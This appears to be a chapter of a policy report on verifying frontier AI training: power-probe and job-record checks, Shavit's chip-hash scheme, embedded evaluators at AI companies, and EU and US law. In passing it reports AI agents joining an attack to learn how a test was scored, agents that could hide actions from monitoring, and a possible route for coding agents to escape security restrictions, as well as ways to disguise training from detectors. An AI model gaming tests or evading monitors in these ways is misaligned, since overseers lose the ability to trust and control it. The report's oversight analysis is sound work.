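Two later experiments measured a single chip. Because software under the operator's control reads a chip's own power figures, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a separate probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. A classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Training leaves a distinctive pattern in the current when it adjusts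 the weights. They also disguised training in four ways. Their improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the samples for three of them. For the fourth, it caught only 48 to 88 per cent until they added another rule, which raised the figure to at least 98 per cent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of the same model of chip doing its declared work, then used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method relies on the reference recording being complete and truthful. If the recording left out some permitted work, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly on that work, which an inspector would notice, but an untruthful recording could make it miss training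 without any sign of trouble.

These are good results for one chip, but if 100,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. Probes also need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. They would be most useful where a company has approval only to run finished models, since any training there would be a breach. At an approved training cluster, the inspector already expects the chips to be training and needs to know which training run they are working on.

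### Job records and how many to check

A job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks, normally records who submitted each job, which chips it used, and when it started and stopped. When a developer rents its chips, an inspector can compare these records with similar information that the cloud operator collects for billing, but there are no outside bills to compare when the developer owns its cluster.

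The simplest check is to add up the chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If declared jobs, repairs and idle time cover 99 per cent of them, 720,000 are unaccounted for, which is about seven times what DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero.

The total can also add up when individual entries are wrong, so the inspector needs to test a sample. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips are working on an undeclared run at any moment, and that she obtains 299 truthful records, each showing what a randomly chosen chip was doing at one moment. By the same arithmetic as for the containment trials, the chance that all 299 show only declared work is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so she has a 95 per cent chance of finding the run. She would need almost the same number of records for a cluster of 50,000 chips as for one of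 500,000.

The calculation assumes that the run is under way every time the inspector takes a record. But 1,000 chips, or 1 per cent of the cluster, could complete a run the size of R1-Zero's in just over four days. If she spread 299 records evenly over a month, her chance of detecting that run would fall to about 34 per cent. She would need roughly 2,200 records to bring it back to 95 per cent. That number is reasonable if she is searching stored logs, but large if she has to visit the chips.

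If the records are not chosen at random, the result applies only to the chips that could have been drawn, so clean records from one hall are no evidence about another. If the records are not truthful, a false record of an undeclared run counts as clean. With half of the run's records false, a sample of 299 would catch the run 78 per cent of the time. With all of them false, the chance is zero, however many records the inspector checks. If the records are neither chosen at random nor truthful, she cannot attach any probability to a clean result.

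Clerical errors can also cause mismatches. If 1 per cent of a law-abiding company's records contain such errors, the same sample of 299 records will turn up at least one mismatch 95 per cent of the time. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a regulator could first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and demand a temporary pause only if doubts remain.

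### Shavit's scheme

An inspector would be able to check more if each chip kept evidence of its past work that the operator could not easily change. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, describes a scheme that uses such evidence to detect large training runs that break agreed rules.

1. Firmware, the basic software built into the chip, pauses work at random moments and copies the model weights in the chip's memory. It computes a hash of them and stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
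2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" containing the data in the order used, the settings, and checkpoints from along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners. They confirm each serial number, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer has to produce a transcript that explains each hash. Inspectors start from one of its checkpoints, re-run the training as far as the next one and compare the results.
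5. Once they accept the transcript, they use it to check the run against the rules, such as a limit on compute or a ban on certain data.

In the fourth step, inspectors look for a close match, because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic make otherwise identical runs diverge. The distance ‖W − W′‖ between the developer's checkpoint W and the inspectors' result W′ must be smaller than a set tolerance.

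Because a chip keeps its hashes, an inspector who visits today can find evidence of a run that ended last week. The number of chips to inspect in each period is at least:

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x(1 − e^(−fm)))] × m/T

Here p is the desired chance of detection and x is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs. Each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, inspectors return every m days, and the run lasts T days.

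In Shavit's example, an owner has 100,000 H100 chips and spreads a run of 1.27×10²⁶ FLOP over a year. The run occupies about 4 per cent of the chips, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and inspections are monthly. About 60 chip inspections a year then give a 90 per cent chance of detection. This figure applies to a run that reaches twice the permitted size, because a snapshot saved before the run passes the limit can't show a violation.

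Smaller runs are much harder to find. Detecting one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,300 inspections a year at the same owner. Shavit estimates that an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so this one company would occupy about 24 inspectors. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took roughly as much chip time as the GPT-3 example, so the scheme needs few inspectors to catch giant pre-training runs but many to catch short reinforcement-learning runs.

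Proving that a transcript is genuine is harder. Researchers had already found ways to fool earlier versions of the re-running test, and Shavit left a secure and efficient version as an open problem. Having the developer commit to its data and settings before training would help. In reinforcement learning, though, the model's own actions produce much of the data during the run, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the commitment to such data.

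Recent prototypes improve individual steps. In *SciCheck* (2026), the person training a model first commits to hashes of the stored checkpoints. A random draw then decides which stretches of training a verifier will re-run, so nobody can prepare those stretches in advance. *ReplayAudit* (2026) re-runs selected stretches of fine-tuning, chosen partly using sealed records of the model's errors and of how far its weights moved. The auditor has to see the model's internal state, and keeping that state private would require further proofs.

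*OVIG* (2026) explains why runs are hard to repeat exactly on training systems designed for speed. Methods that make a run reproducible can increase its cost or change how training normally works. *OVIG* instead compares gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights, and tolerates small numerical differences. An inspector could not yet use any of these systems to reliably check a whole run at a frontier cluster.

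### Reports signed by the chips

O'Gara and colleagues' 2025 survey considers having chips report their work directly. A meter inside the chip would count operations or clock cycles, and the chip would sign the total with a secret key. The inspector would check the signature with a matching public key received beforehand. A valid signature shows that the report came from a chip holding the secret key and that nobody has altered the report since. It does not show that the meter counted correctly or that every chip in the run sent a report, so the survey also considers ways to verify the cluster's layout.

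Nvidia's H100 chip, already on sale, has some of the features a secure meter would need. It can check its firmware when it starts, sign reports and count operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that engineers designed its counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. A secure meter might occupy less than 1 per cent of the chip's circuitry. Time is a bigger obstacle than space, because developing the meter could take 18 months to four years, and it could take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

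Security features in chips have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The survey also describes chips that need a digital licence to run. A regulator could approve a fixed amount of computing, after which the chips would slow down or stop unless it issued another licence. The regulator could then enforce its limit directly through the chips. But whoever controlled the licences could also shut down a company's computing, so an abusive official or someone with a stolen key could do great damage.

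### What computing records leave out

All these methods show only how much computing took place and, at best, which declared run it served. Baker and colleagues caution that even perfect proof that a model stayed below a compute limit does not show whether the limit prevents the harm that worried policymakers.

During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an inspector could have found every chip in place and every hour assigned to the right job, because OpenAI itself had set up the evaluation. Records of outside connections might have alerted the inspector to the attack, but a chip inventory or a count of operations would not have.

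Verification can still make safety testing more useful. Evaluators need to know that the model they tested is the one the company trained and now uses. Checkpoints and signed reports could eventually confirm this, but evaluators would still have to judge the model's behaviour.

### Secrets, security and speed

A full transcript contains many of a developer's most valuable secrets, including its data, training methods and weights. Shavit would have inspectors examine it on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The developer would supply the files, the inspectors would run their checks, and ideally only the verdict would leave the cluster. This would protect trade secrets but create another place from which someone could steal the weights.

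Monitoring devices also create security risks. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar physical signals to recover the structure and weights of models. A probe or network recorder could also contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides inspect the designs, keep the devices as simple as possible, and restrict what data they can send out.

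The checks also slow training. Thousands of chips may have to wait while one saves its weights, and each full checkpoint can take up terabytes of storage until the inspectors have finished with it. Re-running parts of the training uses more computing power. Shavit expects companies to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent. OpenAI accepts roughly 20 per cent for its own safety monitoring, but it chose to do so and sees the results itself.

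Collecting serial numbers, site electricity readings and scheduler records reveals much less and barely affects performance. A regulator could start with these now if it had a legal right to the original records and could question the people who keep them.

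## Inspectors working inside AI companies

A cluster inspector would most need access to original records and the right to question the people who keep them. Officials who supervise the largest US banks already have both powers. Staff of the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) read the banks' internal documents, attend meetings and interview employees throughout the year. Several writers want officials to supervise frontier AI developers in the same way. During 2026, AI companies accepted a weaker arrangement, in which a few outside researchers worked inside them on terms that each company had negotiated and could have refused.

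### How bank examiners work

In 2014 each of the eight largest US bank holding companies had its own Federal Reserve team of 15 to 20 people, who worked on no other bank. A large bank sends its supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and examiners spend most of their time reading them. Occasionally they study one subject in depth, such as how the bank prices a certain type of loan. They usually begin with the bank's own process for managing the risk, and ask managers how they became comfortable with a decision. If the answers are unconvincing, the examiners go through the underlying data themselves.

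A supervisor of an AI developer could work the same way. The regular reports might list each alert about an agent, each paused run and each change in what agents may access. If alerts halved in a month, the supervisor's team would ask whether the agents were behaving better or someone had made the monitor less sensitive. To find out, it could run a sample of old transcripts through the current monitor.

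Examiners put their findings in a letter. The Federal Reserve calls an ordinary finding a "matter requiring attention", and the bank has to reply with a plan and timetable for fixing it. If the bank does too little, the supervisor can move on to formal orders and fines. These letters have little effect if supervisors don't follow up. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough.

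Bank supervisors can work off site because they can read most of a bank's records from anywhere. British supervisors tend to do so, although OCC staff in the United States often have permanent offices inside the banks. Nuclear inspectors have more reason to be on site, since they have to look at pumps and watch repairs. An AI developer is closer to a bank in this respect, but officials would probably examine model weights on the company's premises for security.

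Continuous supervision is expensive, so it makes most sense in an industry with a few large firms that could do great damage. It also suits companies that change quickly or could learn to game a fixed set of reports. Frontier AI fits fairly well. But an examiner at an AI company would have few numerical standards like the legal minimum for a bank's capital, and would have to rely more on judgement.

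### Officials or outside researchers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes that legislators forbid certain activities, such as training above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials could then interview employees at every level, observe meetings and learn about unreleased models. At first they might only pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

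Wills presents this as a way for the government to build expertise without writing rigid rules for risks that are still largely speculative. He acknowledges that the same flexibility may leave a company unsure how to comply, and that an official may act arbitrarily, block useful products or become too deferential. He expects careful design and good hiring to limit these problems, so much depends on whoever drafts the law.

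ARI illustrates its proposal with a fictional year at a developer called Unicorn AI. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works inside the company, modeled on the Federal Reserve's bank teams. They can read the company's internal test results and see who reported a concern to whom, but they do not approve its research plans or sit in on product decisions. Over time they learn which of the company's tests are rigorous, and if a test that used to take six weeks takes two, they ask why. Each quarter, they also make their own estimate of how much of the company's research is automated, to check the figure it reports.

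A different team, from a national laboratory, tests each new model before internal deployment and again before release. The company gives 45 days' notice of internal deployment. The evaluators normally have 30 days, and if they find nothing, the company may go ahead. In the story, they test a version of the model without its safeguards and get further on hacking tasks than the company's testers did, crossing a threshold in the company's framework. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and the company has seven days to respond with a plan. Internal deployment stops in the meantime, as the company's own framework requires.

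Unicorn AI cooperates in the scenario, which makes the procedure look easier than it might be. A developer whose rival was about to release a model could dispute the test instead of accepting it. Training runs in the scenario also don't need approval, so the examiners might know about a badly contained run but would have no routine way to delay it.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposes using third-party evaluators such as METR instead of government officials. A few evaluators would work permanently inside each developer, reading its internal chat, looking through logs and asking executives for meetings. They could contact the government directly and would investigate incidents at its request. Leicht argues that the government lacks the specialists for this work, while evaluators already know the developers' staff, who might say less to someone from the National Security Agency.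 Federal departments are also competing for control of AI policy, and expertise built up in a department that lost could be wasted. He also objects on libertarian grounds to placing officials inside private companies, and wants some distance between the companies and the government.

The evaluators Leicht proposes would have no power to give orders. If they raised an alarm, someone in the White House would call the company. He expects developers to comply to avoid trouble with the administration, particularly since some are preparing to go public. He would prefer legislation but doubts that Congress will act in time, and he admits that his plan replaces one objectionable concentration of power with another.

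Wills and ARI start with legal authority and expect the government to find the experts. Leicht's plan starts with the experts and relies on the authority of the officials they warn. It could begin sooner, but it would protect the public only while those officials wanted to act on the warnings.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Before the attack on Hugging Face, outside evaluators had seen some of what happens inside AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

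The investigation after the attack was more intrusive but short. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a Redwood researcher at first had only two days at OpenAI. The company later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. To read all 70,000 of the agents' messages and files themselves in that time, each investigator would have had to get through almost 3,900 a day.

They gave much of the reading to AI agents instead. They acknowledged in their report that the agents were less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that such tools also need to be evaluated.

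An investigator can measure part of this problem by reading a random sample of the items that the agents marked as harmless. But as with job records, a sample of 299 items with no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of almost 1 per cent. Across 70,000 items, that would be nearly 700 errors, and one of them could be the message that explains an attack.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, called the result "not exactly a complete study", and the investigators' own account supports that description. The number of agents that joined the attack is fairly easy to check against logs. But the conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored depends much more on interpretation, so errors by the AI analysts could affect that conclusion more.

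METR and Redwood conducted a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring the same summer, from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them.

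OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers could not tell whether something important was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

### Promises of employee-level access

On 12 September Amodei promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed such evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thinks the responsibility lies with individual companies, which should not release a product unless they are confident that it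 is safe.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- Embedded assessors keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on what they find.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and allows them to say where they disagree with one another or with its own staff.
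- Assessors publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
- Companies do not retaliate against assessors for unflattering conclusions, and assessors have funding that will survive such conclusions.
- Assessors have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

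GovAI recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and clear routes for escalating concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by a developer. This gives everyone a definite question to debate, but the assessment may not cover dangers about which the developer has made no claim.

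### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Transluce is a non-profit research group, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. METR was already familiar with OpenAI from the summer.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Team and length | Access | Publication | Main limits |
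|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, intermediate versions, code, training data and monitoring records | Two reports with its own conclusions | Agreed models, periods and claims; OpenAI selects the staff and may withhold or redact information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | Unclear | Intermediate versions, records of training and tests, and monitoring records | Unclear | One run at first; the scope of the monitoring assessment was unsettled |
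| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests after training are good enough and, in 2027, how it uses the results | Continues into 2027 | Models, safety documents and researchers | Unclear | OpenAI approves all three in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Will publish some findings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

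*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), gives the fullest account of the terms. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that staff routinely ignored a certain alert, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way, such as from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its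 conclusions.

Apollo may suggest interviewees, but OpenAI chooses them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Assessors may therefore never meet an engineer who has a problem to report.

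METR has more freedom over its methods within the selected run, where it can set its own priorities and choose its experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that the work will be narrower than METR proposed in October. METR said then that assessors would ideally have the same access to the codebase and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Goodfire is the least like an inspector. Mowshowitz thinks its task resembles contract work for OpenAI, and he relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. Its research may well make the models safer, but it is poorly placed to be independent of a customer that once wanted to buy it.

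Some of the critics know the process well. Tomek Korbak, who has since left OpenAI, was its technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the pilots contradict Altman's pledge by treating assessors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors must involve OpenAI's management to have substantive conversations with employees who haven't been approved, and that assessors have no access to the company's internal chat.

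OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. She said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that OpenAI has a process for issuing statements about what they learn informally. Her reply and both criticisms appear in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account from a weak source.

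Raila is right that no official standard exists, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, so OpenAI had a detailed example to follow. Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily choosing capable assessors but still concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise.

The assessors had limited bargaining power. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance signed the open letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms under which OpenAI approves which researchers Transluce may speak to. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided. This is understandable, because an evaluator that refuses a company's terms may get no access at all.

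### Anthropic hires Accenture

Anthropic named its first embedded assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the open letter appeared. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. The assessors are supposed to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of work.

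These plans are closer to employee-level access than the terms OpenAI later agreed with Apollo, but Anthropic said it was still working out many of the details. Accenture's independence is also open to question, because Anthropic is paying it directly and the two companies were already business partners. In December 2025 they had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. That partnership is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition that assessors have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

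Other critics mocked the idea that a consulting firm was qualified for the task, according to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that nobody has standardised the qualifications of an evaluator. Without such a standard, Accenture's defenders would also struggle to prove the critics wrong.

Anthropic says funding for embedded evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported in September that the company's agreement with Accenture is not exclusive and that it promised to name other evaluators "in the coming weeks". Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser,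 has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Google, Meta and the other signatories of the White House accord have promised outside checks too, but the accord leaves them room to decide how much access to give.

### What assessors cannot do

Embedded assessors may know more about AI than any official a government could send. They still lack four things that bank examiners have.

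Private evaluators have no legal power to enter AI companies. A company can decline to renew an agreement after an unfavorable report, or give the next assessor less access. Being a public body does not by itself solve this problem. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, it said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not properly test the final version to confirm the fix, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Like private evaluators, the institute depended on the company's cooperation.

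Assessors may depend for their income on the company they assess. Banks also pay for their own supervision, through compulsory fees, but they cannot replace an examiner they dislike with a more lenient one. Anthropic's suggestion of pooled funding would give assessors similar independence, provided that the companies contributing to the pool did not choose them.

Inspectors cannot insist on speaking to anyone they like. This restriction matters most when managers do not know about a problem or prefer to keep it quiet, because the employees who know about it are then unlikely to be on the approved list.

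Reviewers such as METR and Redwood also cannot order a remedy. They published their findings without having verified OpenAI's repairs. An official with power like that in ARI's scenario could set a deadline, test the repair and keep the model out of use until the repair worked.

Assessors do have one advantage in that they can publish their findings. US bank examiners must generally keep theirs confidential. The dispute in ARI's scenario never becomes public either, so outsiders could not tell whether the examiners had handled it firmly or let the company off. The public could learn more about OpenAI from Apollo's two reports, even with redactions, than from an official's letter. A law could require officials to publish too, by releasing a summary of each serious finding once the company had fixed it.

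### Capture, leaks and a small pool of experts

Examiners who spend years inside one company may come to see problems as its managers do. Some hope for a job there, while others begin to trust the people they work with. David Beim, a business professor who studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis, reported in 2009 that its examiners deferred too much to the banks. One examiner told him he had seen this capture set in within three weeks.

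The danger grows with an examiner's discretion, because a lenient decision is hard to recognise when no rule specifies the right decision. Supervisors can rotate staff, as the NRC does with its resident inspectors, but each move loses some of the familiarity that makes the arrangement useful. Leicht thinks outside evaluators would become more willing to confront developers once a government required their presence, but he still expects them to have blind spots.

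Even examiners who haven't been captured can miss things, because the company collects and summarises most of what they read. The OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in one office lost about $6 billion. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had omitted important information about that office's trades from its reports to the OCC. A team of 10 or 12 at an AI developer would need direct access to logs and would need to check the company's summaries against them routinely.

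AI companies worry that inspectors could leak their secrets. An assessor who works with several developers could carry one company's secrets to another, and Wills warns that hackers could target supervisors themselves. Embedding evaluators in the company can reduce this risk, since nothing sensitive has to leave the building. But company devices and escorts may let the company see what the evaluator is looking at, which could discourage candid interviews and awkward lines of enquiry. A regulator could control leaks without letting the company watch the investigation by supplying its own locked-down machines and keeping its own access logs.

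A shortage of experts may be the biggest constraint. Leicht considers METR the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator and investigator, with Apollo some way behind. OpenAI has agreements with both, Anthropic has been negotiating with METR, and a new government agency would want to hire the same people. Wills suggests that officials could not match the companies' salaries but could attract experts with public service and real decision-making power.

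Inspecting AI companies would require a modest number of examiners by the standards of bank supervision. If all twelve companies in ARI's scenario, including Unicorn AI, had teams of 10 to 12, the government would need 120 to 144 examiners, about as many as the Federal Reserve's eight bank teams had in 2014. Assuming each examiner costs $300,000 per year, 120 would cost $36 million annually. That is more than three times what the Commerce Department's AI testing centre receives in a year, and it does not include the specialists who would test the models.

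Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. They propose dividing the work by how sensitive and safety-critical it is. Public bodies would take part directly in safety tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public oversight, could check a company's governance and security and test models from the outside.

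OpenAI's pilots instead give much of the sensitive work to private organisations, because they have the staff to do it. A government could correct two of these organisations' main weaknesses by giving them legal access and paying them itself, without first recruiting a large staff. Leicht concedes that the government would still need officials able to oversee the evaluators. He expects that to be easier than overseeing training runs, but the officials would have to know enough to recognise when an evaluator had missed something.

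## Approval and inspection powers in current law and pending bills

Unlike embedded assessors, resident inspectors at US nuclear plants have the same immediate access as regular employees. NRC regulations require the plant's owner to provide this access and a rent-free office. No American or European law in force in December 2026 gives officials the same access to a training cluster or requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. China comes closer to requiring approval, because since 2023 companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, although the rules focus heavily on the content the services generate.

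The table asks the same questions of each main instrument. The bills are all proposals in the US Congress.

| Instrument | Status | Trigger | Must officials say yes? | May officials enter or test? | Standard | Who can stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, enforceable against model providers since 2 August 2026 | A general-purpose model offered in the EU; more duties above 10^25 FLOP | No | They may test the model; they may enter premises only in cases about certain AI products | Assess and reduce major risks | The European Commission, within the EU market |
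| California's SB 53 | Law since 1 January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | No | No | The developer's own framework | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | A company offers a model for testing | No | They may test, with consent | No published pass mark | Nobody, under the order's terms |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | A company signs | No | No; it relies on company and outside auditors | The companies' own controls | The company |
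| UK testing | Voluntary | A company agrees | No | They may test, with consent | No binding standard | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 10^26 FLOP; more duties for bigger companies | No, but large developers must register | Licensed private verifiers get access | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Secure AI Act | Bill | Dangerous capabilities | No | The National Security Agency may test | No standard for release | Nobody |
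| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | 10^26 FLOP | No, but developers must take part in testing | The Energy Department tests | The department would develop one | Nobody, if the developer takes part |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Expensive training and high revenue | No | Companies report incidents | The company must be able to shut the system down | The Homeland Security Department |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Bill | Data centres used for AI at scale, or above 20 megawatts with certain equipment | Construction waits for new laws | The Energy Department may inspect | Conditions in those laws | The moratorium stops construction |
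| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | "Advanced" AI | Yes | Yes, by one press account | Rules from a new department | The new department |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission may learn of a run before it ends, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply.

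Providers in this group must also evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The security duty is the closest thing in European or American law to a standard for a frontier training cluster, but it is very general, because the Act requires only an "adequate" level of protection.

If the Commission's AI Office suspects that a developer's model weights could easily be stolen, the Commission can use Article 91 of the EU AI Act to demand the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines, according to the legal website Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. They can request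 access to the model through a software interface or to its source code. The office can also open an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

Article 93 then lets the Commission tell the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures apply to the EU market, so they could keep a dangerous model from European customers while its developer continued to train it outside the EU.

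Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company solely for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

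On 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after these powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. One set concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations, monitoring of models after release, and protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

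Officials have therefore begun using binding powers to ask how developers protect their models, but these requests only produce documents. An inspector checking whether a sandbox had a route to the internet would have to rely on the company's description or move on to an evaluation under Article 92, which provides access to the model but not to the building.

According to Mondaq, Article 75a of the Act does let the AI Office interview people and inspect a provider's premises when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive authority. These include products whose maker also supplies the underlying model. An investigation of a chatbot might therefore bring inspectors into the developer's offices, but Article 75a does not give them the same power when they investigate the model itself. Most frontier clusters are also in the United States, where European officials have no authority to force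 entry.

Internal deployment is another weak point. The duties mainly concern models that companies place on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that an American company uses only internally. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It has no duty to do so, and developers do not need a favourable result to release a model.

The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the AI Office in 2024. The office oversees many AI products as well as models, and its staff also work on standards, research and industrial policy. It can hire outside experts for an evaluation, but such experts are scarce. Complaints are a cheaper source of information. Companies that build products on other developers' models have a legal right to complain to the office, and they may notice a fault before an official does.

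### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to send the state's emergency services office a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

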